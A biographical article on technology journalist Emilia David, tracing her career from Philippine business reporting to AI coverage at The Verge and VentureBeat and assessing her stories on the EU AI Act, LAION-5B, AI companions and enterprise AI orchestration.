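# Emilia David: Career and AI Reporting at The Verge and VentureBeat

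## From business news in Manila to technology reporting in New York, 2008–2023

Emilia David is a technology journalist in New York and the senior AI reporter at VentureBeat, a news site about technology for businesses. She is known for covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request), first at the consumer technology site The Verge and, since June 2024, at VentureBeat. She focuses there on enterprise AI, which organisations buy or build for their own operations.

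Before 2016, David wrote about electricity tariffs, trade talks and steel prices. Her VentureBeat author page, *Emilia David*, still lists commodities, energy, trade policy and labour among her subjects. She began writing about AI at a magazine covering financial market technology, which she joined more than six years before ChatGPT made AI a subject for general readers.

### BusinessWorld and the Manila press rooms

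The earliest job on David's *Resume* is at BusinessWorld, which she describes as the oldest daily business newspaper in the Philippines. She worked there from July 2008 to September 2013. She has a degree in comparative literature from the University of the Philippines Diliman, according to *Emilia David*, a student biography from the CUNY Graduate School of Journalism. She says she became a journalist because her mother was a newspaper columnist.

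Until June 2012, David covered energy, telecommunications, transportation, health, labour, education and politics. Then, as a senior reporter, she took on trade and joined the presidential press corps. She wrote daily stories, features and stock-market round-ups. The exclusives she highlights from those years include stories on renewable energy tariffs, the effects of privatising the energy sector, and Philippine participation in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that a group of Pacific countries was then negotiating.

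By David's account, exclusives were hard to get in Manila. In Big Valley Marketing's 2025 podcast interview, *Emilia David, Senior AI Reporter, VentureBeat*, she said that reporters there compete but move as a pack. Each of her beats had a press room, where reporters discussed which stories to cover and which officials to approach together. Anyone who published a story alone could expect colleagues to ask why she hadn't told them. Officials saw little point in talking to one reporter when they could get more publicity by talking to the whole room. In New York, David has no reporters working beside her to keep a story from, so scoops simply happen. She is a little surprised that this creates more camaraderie among American reporters, though she remains close to her old colleagues in Manila.

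David describes Philippine news writing as similar to wire copy from an agency such as the Associated Press. Readers want to know at once what has happened, and the reporter adds background but no personality. She thinks this kind of news is still slanted through the choice of stories and of people to quote, where readers have more trouble noticing it. American outlets gave her far more room to editorialise, which she thinks can be good or bad but makes for livelier reading. It took her years to put a recognisable voice into a straight news story, and she told Big Valley Marketing that she was still learning.

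It is hard to tell how much of this is a contrast between two countries. David mentions that American courts and police beats also have press rooms, but she was struck that every beat in Manila had one. None of her staff jobs in the United States has been on a beat with a press room. A White House reporter would probably recognise more of the Manila system than a reporter who phones software companies from a desk. Her account is therefore good evidence of what changed for her, but weaker evidence about the American press in general.

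### CUNY and the first American jobs

In 2013 David left for the journalism school of the City University of New York (CUNY), now the Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism. She had been a reporter for five years, and she doubted she would learn much at a school in Manila, where her classmates would be people she already worked with. Online news was also expanding fast in the United States. BuzzFeed and HuffPost were at their height, while she could think of only one purely digital publication in the Philippines, Rappler. She planned to learn how this kind of journalism worked and take that knowledge home.

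CUNY appealed to her because it taught practice more than theory. As a student, she covered Community Board 11, a local body in Harlem. She went to its meetings, got to know elected officials and learned how the city issues liquor and parking licences. She calls the experience a crash course in American field reporting. She specialised in business and economics, did mostly data journalism, and learned to edit audio and video, which she now seldom does. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave her a scholarship.

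Two internships followed in 2014. From May to August, she did research for the investigative reporter Tom Robbins on a project about people losing jobs because of uncorrected errors in criminal records. During that internship, she also published a piece in DNAinfo, a local news site, about a housing lottery. From September to December, she was at CNBC.com, where she prepared wire stories for the web and reported some of her own.

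Her first staff job in the United States, at American Metal Market from March 2015 to March 2016, took her into the trade press, which serves people who work in a single industry, such as metals or capital markets. She wrote daily copy for the website and a subscriber PDF, along with earnings reports and stories on steel distributors, the titanium market and aerospace. She also priced commodities, including titanium, steel beams and coated sheet. Pricing a commodity meant finding out what buyers and sellers were paying and publishing a figure, which subscribers might use in their own negotiations.

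### WatersTechnology and the first AI stories

David moved to WatersTechnology in April 2016 and stayed for four years, longer than at any other American employer up to 2023. The magazine covers the software and data that banks, exchanges and asset managers use. It is named after Dennis Waters, who founded it in 1993, as its editor Anthony Malakian explained in the magazine's *Technology is About More than Technology*. David reported breaking news, wrote long features for the print edition and sometimes hosted the podcast.

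Much of the news was very specialised. For instance, WatersTechnology (2019) carried her report on the consolidated audit trail, a database where US securities firms have to report their trades, in its October issue. The database's operator had hired the telecommunications company CenturyLink to provide private connections for firms that didn't want to send files through a web portal. A month earlier, WatersTechnology (2019) had run a cover story by her profiling Souheil Badran, an executive who was then overhauling technology at the insurer Northwestern Mutual.

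David also first wrote about AI at WatersTechnology. The site's archive of her articles, *Emilia David*, lists two early examples among headlines about a new administration's plans for financial regulation, which suggests they date from early 2017. One reports that Bloq, a blockchain company, had bought Skry, which made anomaly-detection software, to lay the groundwork for AI on blockchain. The other is an opinion column, *Skynet Is Falling: A Rational Fear of AI*, whose title refers to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. In it, David accepted that AI had benefits but confessed that each new advance also scared her. She traces her writing voice to later jobs, but she was already writing in the first person in this column for a trade magazine.

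In a second column, *The Philosopher's Drone*, David took up bias and asked whether AI developers in the capital markets should have to take social science classes. The column probably appeared around spring 2018, judging by the stories listed near it in *Machine learning*, WatersTechnology's list of its stories on that subject. (Machine learning is AI in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote.) Her example was the archive of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal. The emails are free and public, so developers used them to teach programs how people speak and act, but experts saw a problem with building a supposedly unbiased technology on them.

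The worry is sound, since a program that learns language from one company's staff will pick up their habits. But David also wrote that the Enron emails were the foundation for most aspects of machine training, which was far too strong a claim. Her own magazine, WatersTechnology, printed counterexamples within the year. In the late-2018 feature *Deep Learning*, Credit Suisse described a system that drew on more than 3 million of the bank's own emails and 500,000 meeting notes, and Orbital Insight used satellite pictures of oil tanks to estimate how full they were.

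That feature also gives a fair idea of what AI meant on this beat before generative AI. Banks were experimenting, and many of the experiments failed. The chief data scientist of a team at UBS Asset Management built a program over a weekend that taught itself to play Tetris, then tried the same approach on trading shares. Once he included transaction costs, the best strategy the program found was not to trade.

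David's longest surviving treatment of machine learning from these years is *Embracing the Numbers*, a four-page feature in the October 2019 issue. She opens with baseball's adoption of statistics, then turns to fund managers who pick shares themselves. Index funds, which just track a market, were outperforming these managers, which made their fees hard to justify. Some firms had therefore begun to analyse data about their own staff. Essentia Analytics, a London company, searched a manager's past trades for patterns, such as a tendency to hold losing positions too long, and sent "nudges", tailored questions timed to the manager's decisions. Glue42 tracked which applications traders opened, for how long and with how many mouse clicks, so that a firm could compare its stronger traders with the rest. Nice Actimize, which already sold software that searched staff communications for signs of fraud,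 was now using the same techniques to find out whether brokers who made more small talk also made more sales.

The trend David draws from this is plausible, but her evidence for it is thin. Three of the four people she quotes work for companies that sell the products. The fourth, Brandon Snow of Cambridge Global Asset Management, was a customer of Essentia. He is the most useful source because he admits to difficulties. He tested the software alone for a year before his team agreed to join, and the rest of the firm was still wary. Glue42 told David that JP Morgan Wealth Management had its software on 15,000 desks, but the bank declined to discuss how it used the software. David gives no figure for how much anyone's results improved. She notes that most users were early adopters, but still concludes that the new technologies let people make at least small improvements, which nobody in the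 article had demonstrated.

Still, the feature clearly shows the skill she says she learned at the magazine. She told Big Valley Marketing that her job was to take capital markets technology, make it interesting and extrapolate a trend from it, and she still works that way. She also learned there what large organisations care about when they buy technology, which she had not thought much about before. She credits the magazine with teaching her to talk to engineers, understand their language and work out what a technical detail means for a wider trend. She says she wouldn't be at VentureBeat without that early start on AI. *Embracing the Numbers* shows her ability to identify trends better than her ability to talk to engineers, because all four people she quotes in it are executives.

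Some of the credit belongs to the beat, since a reporter at WatersTechnology could hardly have avoided machine learning. In the publication's *Machine Learning Takes Hold in the Capital Markets*, Malakian counted more than 100 articles in 2019 that touched on the subject, though he conceded that some covered it only superficially.

### Venture capital, Insider and the hiring notices

David left WatersTechnology in April 2020. From June to September that year she was weekend editor at Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, where she managed freelance writers, edited their articles and wrote breaking news. In April 2021 she joined Venture Capital Journal for a year. She reported on venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and on the investors who fund them. She also wrote long articles for a print magazine again.

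From April 2022 to May 2023, she worked at Insider, which had a much wider readership than her previous employer and has since returned to its old name, Business Insider. By her own description, she was on the technology analysis team and wrote about corporate strategy, the effects of layoffs at technology companies and the rise of generative AI, and also covered venture capital and financial technology start-ups. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about seven months after she joined, and generative AI became the biggest story in technology news while she was on the team.

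At Insider, she also began to move away from the wire style she had brought from Manila. She had to learn to write conversationally instead of "just dictating information". She says the editor Matt Weinberger helped her greatly with this, though she thinks her voice came through most strongly later, at The Verge. Writing analysis was also new to her. She had to work out what was going on in technology, and she doubts she could have written such pieces when she started out.

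Talking Biz News, a website about business journalists, announced three of these moves, and its notices confirm the order of employers on David's résumé. They also mention her master's degree from CUNY. She leaves that degree and her first one out of the résumé, but both appear in *Emilia David*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts. In April 2021 Talking Biz News gave the name of her new employer as "Venture Capital Reporter". This looks like a mistake, because its later notices and her résumé both give Venture Capital Journal.

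The disagreement about Insider matters more. In *Insider hires David to cover venture capital*, Roush mentioned no other subject, and when The Verge hired her in 2023 to cover AI, Talking Biz News again said she had covered venture capital at Insider since April 2022. These notices alone would lead a reader to conclude that The Verge had given its AI beat to a reporter on start-up funding. David lists the technology analysis team first, and generative AI first among her subjects there. Both accounts can be true if Insider hired her for one job and her work then shifted, which would fit her recollection of sitting on the analysis desk. The 2023 notice also suggests that she was moving directly from Insider to The Verge, but by her own dates she left Insider in May and started at The Verge in July.

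## AI reporter at The Verge, 2023–2024

David reported on AI for The Verge on a fixed-term contract from July 2023 to June 2024. Talking Biz News announced her appointment in 2023. After years of writing for people who might buy software for a bank, she was now writing for people who might use a chatbot. She covered generative AI products that readers could try and the laws that governments were drafting to regulate them.

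### Formats and voice

David's shortest pieces were link posts, a few sentences that sent readers to a company's announcement or another outlet's story. Her author page at The Verge lists several from March 2024. In one, she passed on news from Windows Central that free users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were getting a newer model. In another, she summarised a New York Times story on Covariant, a start-up whose software lets sorting robots learn from video and text. When the property site Redfin added a chatbot, she wrote that it would tell her whether "the house I can't afford" was in a walkable district.

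She also wrote news reports, explainers and first-person product tests. A later version of her author page lists an explainer on where the money from the CHIPS Act, a US subsidy for chip factories, had gone. Beside it is a post about Google's advertisement for its Gemini models, in which David could hardly believe that the world had reached "the LLM ad phase of this reality". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

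David told Big Valley Marketing that her voice was strong at The Verge because readers already have an idea of who writes for the site, and she could fit into that voice. On an enterprise publication, she has to decide how much of herself to put into a story about somebody else's company. She credits Adi Robertson, an editor at The Verge, with pushing her, as Matt Weinberger had done at Insider.

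This voice is strong in her link posts, but her reports on European law and on abuse imagery are much closer to the wire style she had learned in Manila. The difference seems sensible, since jokes would be out of place in a story about child abuse.

### The EU AI Act

David covered the European Union's AI Act for most of her contract. The law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses outright, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems in fields such as education and policing, and imposes few requirements on most others.

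In July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, David reported that GitHub, Hugging Face and other organisations wanted better protection for open-source AI, which anyone may use and modify. They had signed EleutherAI's position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, along with Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that she wrote about again that year. GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might apply rules for commercial products to projects that other people build on. A volunteer who published some code could then face duties meant for a company selling a finished system.

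The coalition got much of what it wanted. After negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023, David reported in *The EU AI Act passed — now comes the waiting* that the Act's fines would not apply to open-source developers. She quoted GitHub's chief legal officer welcoming the exemption and noted that Microsoft owns GitHub.

Her main point was that little would change soon. Paul Barrett of New York University expected the deal to have little direct effect on American developers in the short run, because it probably wouldn't apply until 2025. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University doubted that it would change how companies handle data at all. Companies might have to publish a summary of their models' training data, but the Act left copyrighted material to existing law and gave developers no reason to avoid using it. France, Germany and Italy had also lobbied for softer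 rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and had won concessions.

David's sourcing here is better than in her 2019 feature on fund managers, which relied on vendors. She drew on six experts. Some also had a commercial interest, including the head of a company that sells AI governance tools and the head of strategy at a privacy platform, but the two academics made the sharpest judgements.

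The European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, with 523 votes in favour. David and her colleague Jess Weatherbed covered the vote in *The EU AI Act passed — here's what comes next*, which gave a timetable counted from the day the law entered into force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that day as 1 August 2024. The table compares their timetable with the position in early December 2026.

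| Rules | Timetable in March 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | 6 months | Eight bans in force since 2 February 2025, a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 12 months | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Up to 36 months | Main duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

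The timetable held except for high-risk systems, which were delayed. The law firm White & Case explained in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that companies needed more time, partly because many of the technical standards they were supposed to follow didn't exist yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Barrett's guess of 2025 was right for the first bans, and David was right that enforcement would take years. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests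 for information*), more than two and a half years after the deal.

David got one thing wrong when she wrote that the Act would not apply retroactively to existing models, only to future versions of GPT, Llama or Gemini. Companies that had general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. This was an easy mistake to make in December 2023, when the deal was days old, but the March article reused most of the December text, including the mistake.

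### Abuse imagery in LAION-5B

On 20 December 2023, David again covered LAION, one of the groups that had asked for open-source protection. LAION manages LAION-5B, an index of billions of links to online images, each with a text description. Stability AI had used part of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery*, David reported that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to illegal images in the index.

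The researchers searched the dataset without looking at the pictures, by using hashes, a kind of fingerprint that a program computes from an image. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compare hashes with databases of known abuse material, which child protection organisations maintain. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them "where possible". This kind of search mostly finds images already identified as abuse material, so any total it gives is a minimum.

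David put the total at "at least 1,679" illegal images. Other outlets reported 1,008 validated cases, and the observatory itself announced only hundreds of known images. These figures probably count different stages of the work. A match in a database is strong evidence, but the Canadian centre still had to confirm it and could not do so in every case. David blurred this difference by giving one number and then writing that the centre had verified the results, so a reader would assume that it had confirmed all 1,679. It is safest to conclude that outside experts confirmed about a thousand and that the real number was higher.

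The story has other signs of haste. Its first version said that Google had trained its Imagen model on LAION-5B, when Google had used an older and smaller LAION dataset. The Verge corrected this the same day. The statements from LAION and Stability AI came from Bloomberg. But David carefully explained that illegal images in a dataset don't necessarily affect what a model produces, though the model may still have learned something from them. She also passed on the researchers' concern that repeated copies of the same picture can reinforce the image of a particular victim.

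LAION took the dataset offline immediately. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, after working with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain to delete more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The cleaned dataset did not fix the models that developers had already trained. David had reported that Stanford's researchers recommended withdrawing these where feasible, but one older version of Stable Diffusion stayed easily available until August 2024, when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face. A researcher at Berkeley had asked days earlier why it was still there. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, was still calling for the withdrawal of other "tainted models".

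On 2 December 2026, the EU addressed part of the problem by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Act had no such ban when David covered it in 2023 and 2024. Legislators added it in the same amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

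### AI companions

In *Why people are falling in love with AI chatbots*, a 7 March 2024 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, David told the editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, that people given the power to make a fake girlfriend will make one. She repeated the point in a link post and said she thought of it whenever she read about companion apps, even those with other goals.

She saw dating apps using generative AI to help people find each other, while companion apps offered a chatbot to talk to instead. Established companies such as Tinder and Bumble mainly wanted better matching, but start-ups had stranger ideas. Volar, for example, tried to get small talk out of the way by giving each user an AI assistant that exchanged six messages with a possible partner's assistant before the humans took over. David doubted that this would lead to deeper conversation.

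Volar told David that 30% to 40% of its users had met in person, but couldn't say whether any had become couples. The trial was small and, when she first spoke to the company, limited to Austin. She had not been able to try the app. David didn't emphasize the figure, which is weak evidence because it came only from the company. She also didn't think start-ups like Volar threatened Match Group, which owns Tinder. She said they attracted attention because they used AI, but they were small and lacked support from the biggest investors.

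The founder of Replika, the best-known companion app, began by building a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Users now create their own characters. David thought the word "companion" left the app's purpose unclear, because a companion can be a friend or a lover. She had tried Tomo, a mental health app connected with Replika, and found that it added to the confusion by using the same technology to get people to open up.

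Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had examined companion apps and found many that promised to help with mental health. David pointed out that one app's terms of service described it as mere software and denied liability for anything it told the user. Users thought of such an app as a confidant, although its developers still considered it a tool. Replika's users had encountered the same difference in expectations in 2023, when the company removed erotic role play and upset people who had come to rely on it. David answered "not yet" when Patel asked whether the industry now understood that it couldn't change these products as freely as other software.

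OpenAI's ban on companion bots in its GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, did not help much either. David had reported that girlfriend bots were spreading there anyway. Anyone could make one quickly, so OpenAI could not remove them all. Replika said it didn't sell users' data, but many other bots were each made by one or two developers who, in David's view, stored people's secrets and hoped nothing would go wrong.

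David was sympathetic to users of AI companion apps. She argued that people grow attached to things they use a lot, even their cars, and that a chatbot, unlike a car, talks back. A shy person could in principle practise on a companion and then make a human friend, but few people used the apps this way and few companies encouraged it. She asked why people who can design a perfect friend would want to talk to anyone else.

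David recommended that products meant to create a connection tell users immediately that they are not talking to a person. She also wanted governments and mental health professionals to accept that some people open up more easily to a machine, and to plan their services accordingly. Her first recommendation is now law in the EU. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that chatbots there have had to tell users they are dealing with AI since August 2026. The rule should help against bots that pose as people, but it will do less for Replika's users, who generally know what they are talking to and love it anyway. David partly conceded this when she said that many people would ignore the warning.

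She also predicted that falling in love with a chatbot would remain niche because society is slow to accept people who depart from the norm. She compared this to same-sex marriage, which took a long time to win acceptance. But many countries did eventually accept it, so the comparison is better evidence that chatbot romance will spread slowly than that it will stay niche. Stigma is also a poor guide to how many people use companion chatbots, since Patel said in the same episode that Replika already had millions of users.

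### The open letter and the odd apartment

In June 2024, the last month of David's contract, a group of AI company employees published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about their employers' technology. David appears to have written The Verge's article on the letter, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, let staff speak publicly and not retaliate against them. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were too weak because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories about AI was not illegal.

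The report describes the demands clearly but wrongly attributes the letter to 13 former OpenAI employees. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also named both companies. The error made a complaint about the whole industry look like a dispute between OpenAI and its former employees.

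The report mentions the letter's warning about human extinction in one sentence, then turns to "more down-to-earth problems" such as copyright violations, illegal images and the imitation of real people. That emphasis was natural for David, who had spent the year covering training data and fake girlfriends, but it was odd in a story about people whose concern was that the public couldn't hear about the larger risks.

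According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the letter, along with anger over the restrictive papers that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign, contributed to a campaign for new legislation that led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. The EU's AI Office now runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to Gao.

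That month David also tested apps that use AI to redesign a room, and described the results in *AI design apps made my new apartment look odd*. She had thought the apps could help her plan the space, but concluded that "they're not quite ready yet", a judgment based on one apartment and the apps available in mid-2024. By then she had begun to think that the more interesting uses of AI were in business, and she was about to move to a site that covered them.

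## Senior AI reporter at VentureBeat since June 2024

David moved to VentureBeat in June 2024, the month her contract at The Verge ended. She told Big Valley Marketing that she had always known the Verge job was temporary and had spent some of it thinking about what to do next. She liked covering AI policy and considered it important, but she wanted to write about how businesses use generative AI, because she expected the technology to succeed or fail there. The Verge wrote for consumers, and most of the other jobs she could have applied for probably wouldn't have let her focus on business use either. VentureBeat had an opening, and she knew what kinds of stories it wanted.

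VentureBeat describes its readers as technology leaders at mid-sized companies, such as IT directors, product leaders, engineers and security staff. David had written for a similar audience at WatersTechnology, whose readers also chose and ran software for their employers, but her VentureBeat readers can work in any industry.

She also joined VentureBeat with the theory that generative AI was following the pattern of cloud technology, which she says has since proved true. She didn't explain the comparison in the interview. In cloud computing, companies rent computing power and software from a few large providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, instead of running everything on their own machines. If AI followed the same path, the interesting questions for a reporter would be what companies hand over to the providers and how much control they keep.

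Descriptions of her beat differ. Her VentureBeat author page lists policy, responsible and ethical AI, and productivity platforms. Her *Resume* lists AI orchestration first, then new models and responsible AI frameworks, and in the interview she called her beat orchestration and applied AI. The author page may be older, since its topics would suit a reporter who had just come from covering the EU AI Act. The résumé better matches the articles described below.

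### What AI orchestration is

AI orchestration is the software that connects models, data, agents and applications, and manages and monitors how they work together. (An AI agent is a system built on a model that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools.) Suppose that a clothing shop has an online assistant that can handle refunds:

1. A customer writes that she returned a coat and hasn't had her money back. The shop's application sends her message and account number to the orchestration software.
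2. The software identifies this as a question about a refund and passes it to the refunds agent.
3. The agent looks up her order and the shop's refund policy in the company's databases. It has permission to read her orders but nobody else's.
4. The agent sends the message, the order and the policy to an AI model. The model returns a decision that the shop owes her $80, along with a draft reply.
5. The software checks whether the agent may pay out $80 without a person's approval. If it may, the agent makes the payment and the application shows the customer the reply.

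To provide what engineers call observability, the software also records the input, output, duration and cost of every step. If the shop starts paying the wrong refunds, its engineers can use these records to find out whether the agent fetched an old policy or the model misapplied the current one.

David describes AI orchestration as getting from point A, the model, to point B, the application, with enough control that the business doesn't "accidentally launch nuclear codes or something". She says businesses have always used some form of orchestration to make their software work together, but AI orchestration has more steps and built-in observability.

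Arguably the biggest difference is that a model may give different answers for the same order, while a conventional refund program always gives the same one. This is why the shop needs the check in step 5. In VentureBeat's *Google's Managed Agents API promises one-call deployment*, Arie Trouw, the founder of the technology company XYO, warned that developers would replace predictable services with probabilistic ones, with surprising results for users or, at worst, corrupted data.

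The task gets harder if the shop's agent has to ask a courier's agent whether the coat has arrived, because a different company may have built the courier's agent on a different model. Google designed its Agent2Agent protocol for this situation. VentureBeat's *Google's Agent2Agent interoperability protocol aims to standardize agentic communication* explains that each agent publishes a "card", a small file describing what it can do. The agent with the user's request, which Google calls the client agent, reads the cards and chooses a suitable remote agent to do the work. The protocol defines the stages of the task, the messages the agents exchange and the formats they can read. Google regards it as a complement to Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects a model to tools and data.

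More than 50 companies had signed up as partners when Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025, but Rao Surapaneni, the Google Cloud executive in charge, conceded that adoption hadn't reached a tipping point. A standard like this is useful only if other companies adopt it too, and they may hesitate if one of the big AI companies controls it. In August 2026 the protocol's backers said they were moving it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees the Model Context Protocol, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

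By 2026 the large providers were also taking over orchestration. Companies used to direct their agents with a separate layer of software above the model. Google's Managed Agents service, introduced at its I/O conference, is supposed to replace weeks of preparation with a single request to Google's servers. Google runs the model, the software that drives it and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can act without damaging other systems. Anthropic's competing service, Claude Managed Agents, also puts orchestration in the model layer but leaves customers in control of execution, VentureBeat reported. Amazon focuses more on what each agent is authorised to do.

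This is the best support for David's cloud theory. The shop could now rent nearly everything in the five steps from one supplier, much as it rents its servers, and would then find it hard to leave. Many companies seem to have noticed this danger. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which the typical company ran three orchestration platforms at once, partly because it didn't fully trust any single vendor with security and permissions. It also reports that 21% of companies had no way to halt an agent's spending in real time, so they still lack the control that David puts at the centre of her definition.

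A later VentureBeat survey is relevant to her decision to cover how a model reaches its users as well as the model itself. Companies have installed software that should let an engineer switch models by changing one line of code. But *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that among respondents whose companies had replaced the model in a working application in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. This includes 36% who said it took more than a month, while only 13% said it took almost no effort. These are respondents' own estimates, but the gap between one line of code and a month of work is too wide for bad memory to explain. A better model appears every few months, so a company that wants to keep up has to do this work repeatedly.

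### Her articles

Four of David's articles from her first year at VentureBeat are about new products that could each be part of a system like the shop's.

In December 2024 she covered Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from written descriptions. Such a model clearly suited advertising and training films, but a company planning to use it seriously would also need to know how to get access and who would own the results.

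Her April 2025 article on Embed 4 is closer to the orchestration beat. Embed 4, made by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, converts text and images into lists of numbers called embeddings. Items with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search system can find the right page of a contract even if the page and the question have no words in common. The agent in the refund example could use this to find the relevant part of the shop's policy. Few consumers will ever knowingly use an embedding model, but even the best chatbot will give a company wrong answers if its agents fetch the wrong documents.

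The following month David wrote about Jules, Google's coding agent. A developer gives it a job, such as fixing a bug, and Jules works on a copy of the code on Google's servers while the developer does something else. It then presents its changes for approval. Jules is a simple example of an agent in David's sense, since it uses a set of tools to carry out a task of several steps and a person can reject the changes. The main question for the head of a software team is how much time people will spend checking the work.

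She also covered FLUX.1 Kontext in May 2025. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, is a German start-up whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion. Kontext accepts a picture as well as written instructions, so a retailer can change the background of a handbag photo from a studio to a beach without changing the handbag. This matters more to retailers than to hobbyists because a catalogue has to show the product the shop sells.

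These subjects, except Embed 4, would also have suited The Verge, but David now writes for different readers. At The Verge, she could try an app on her own apartment and tell people whether she liked it. A company choosing an embedding model needs to know whether it will work with the company's documents, security rules and existing software, which a reporter can't determine by trying the product for an afternoon. David therefore depends more on what developers and their customers tell her, as she did at WatersTechnology. Her experience interviewing engineers there helps, but she again risks relying too much on vendors.

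### How she uses AI in her reporting

David mostly uses ChatGPT, which she puts down to laziness, because it is installed on her laptop and she has used it the longest. She has set up a custom version to represent VentureBeat's readers, with a description of the audience the site wants. She gives it a research paper and asks for a summary and whether the paper would interest such a reader. After some back and forth, she takes the idea to her editors, who approve or reject it. She then gives their comments to the chatbot so that it can use them when she next asks how to strengthen a pitch or improve a headline. She rewrites its output before she submits anything.

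She says this has cut the time she needs just to read a paper, "not even to understand it", from about an hour and a half to 30 minutes, and that she can finish a story about a paper in a day with time left for other work. She also relies on the transcription service Otter for technical interviews and keeps trying its competitors. She told Big Valley Marketing that transcription is the best thing to have come out of AI.

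The transcript of that interview, which looks machine-made, shows why a reporter still has to check transcripts. It gives the first name of Adi Robertson, David's editor at The Verge, as "Adw", and the written introduction once calls David "Amelia". Anyone who knows them will catch these mistakes, but a wrong figure in a conversation about software would be harder to notice. David can go back to the recording to check.

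Mistakes in a summary are more serious because the summary can still read well. A paper might report that an agent succeeded on a hundred simplified tasks, and the summary might mention only that it succeeded. David would find the missing condition if she went back to the paper, but she saves an hour by not reading it. Her errors at The Verge over LAION-5B and the open letter show how easily a writer on a deadline can lose this kind of detail even without a chatbot. Summaries seem safe enough for deciding which papers deserve attention, but she needs to read at least the methods and results herself before she writes about one.

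A different risk is that her simulated reader will tend to favour stories like those her editors have already approved, because it is based on their past decisions and VentureBeat's idea of its audience. An unusual paper could fail the test and never reach an editor. David describes the chatbot as a sounding board and leaves the final decision to people, but this reduces the risk only for the ideas she pitches.

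VentureBeat encouraged this sort of experiment. Dave Reddy, the podcast's host, recalled editorial director Michael Nuñez saying he got upset if his staff weren't using AI. In the interview, David volunteered that the site also illustrates articles with the image generator Midjourney, and acknowledged the question of whose art had trained it. Readers can see from the picture credits that AI made an illustration, but they have no comparable way to see that a chatbot helped a reporter choose or understand a paper.

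### VentureBeat's turn to research and her present role

After David joined, VentureBeat hired Karyne Levy from TechCrunch as managing editor. At the time, it said that a news site has to offer more than second-hand information because companies and experts can now publish directly. It planned to survey its readers about what they buy and what goes wrong, and to coordinate its articles, research, newsletters and events. It later hired Rob Strechay, an industry analyst, as its first Lead Analyst, according to the author page of Matt Marshall, VentureBeat's founder and editor in chief.

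Much of this research concerns David's beat. In May 2026 "Orchestration" was the first section on VentureBeat's front page. The site has surveyed companies about agent orchestration several times since, but other people wrote up the results. Taryn Plumb wrote the August story on runaway spending. Marshall reported in September that twice as many companies used OpenAI's orchestration platform as Anthropic's, and he also wrote the November story on swapping models.

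The surveys could make David less dependent on vendors, because she can now compare their promises with answers from people who have to make the products work. But they also give VentureBeat an interest in the subject, because it now reports its own research as news. VentureBeat also sells space to the industry. In May 2026, the first item under "Orchestration" was an article by Apptio, an IBM company, which the site labelled as partner content.

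The latest dated evidence of David's position is her 2025 interview with Big Valley Marketing. Her undated résumé lists the VentureBeat job as her current one. VentureBeat's *Contact* page, which also has no date, lists her on the AI beat with Carl Franzen and Nuñez, but it may be outdated, since *VentureBeat editorial director departs* (Roush, 2026) reported on 4 September that Nuñez had left. It is therefore safe to say that David was VentureBeat's senior AI reporter in 2025, and she may well still be. Nuñez's departure may not have changed who decides on her stories, because Franzen, the executive editor, was already in charge of news decisions when Levy arrived.

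## Her stated views on AI and how they hold up

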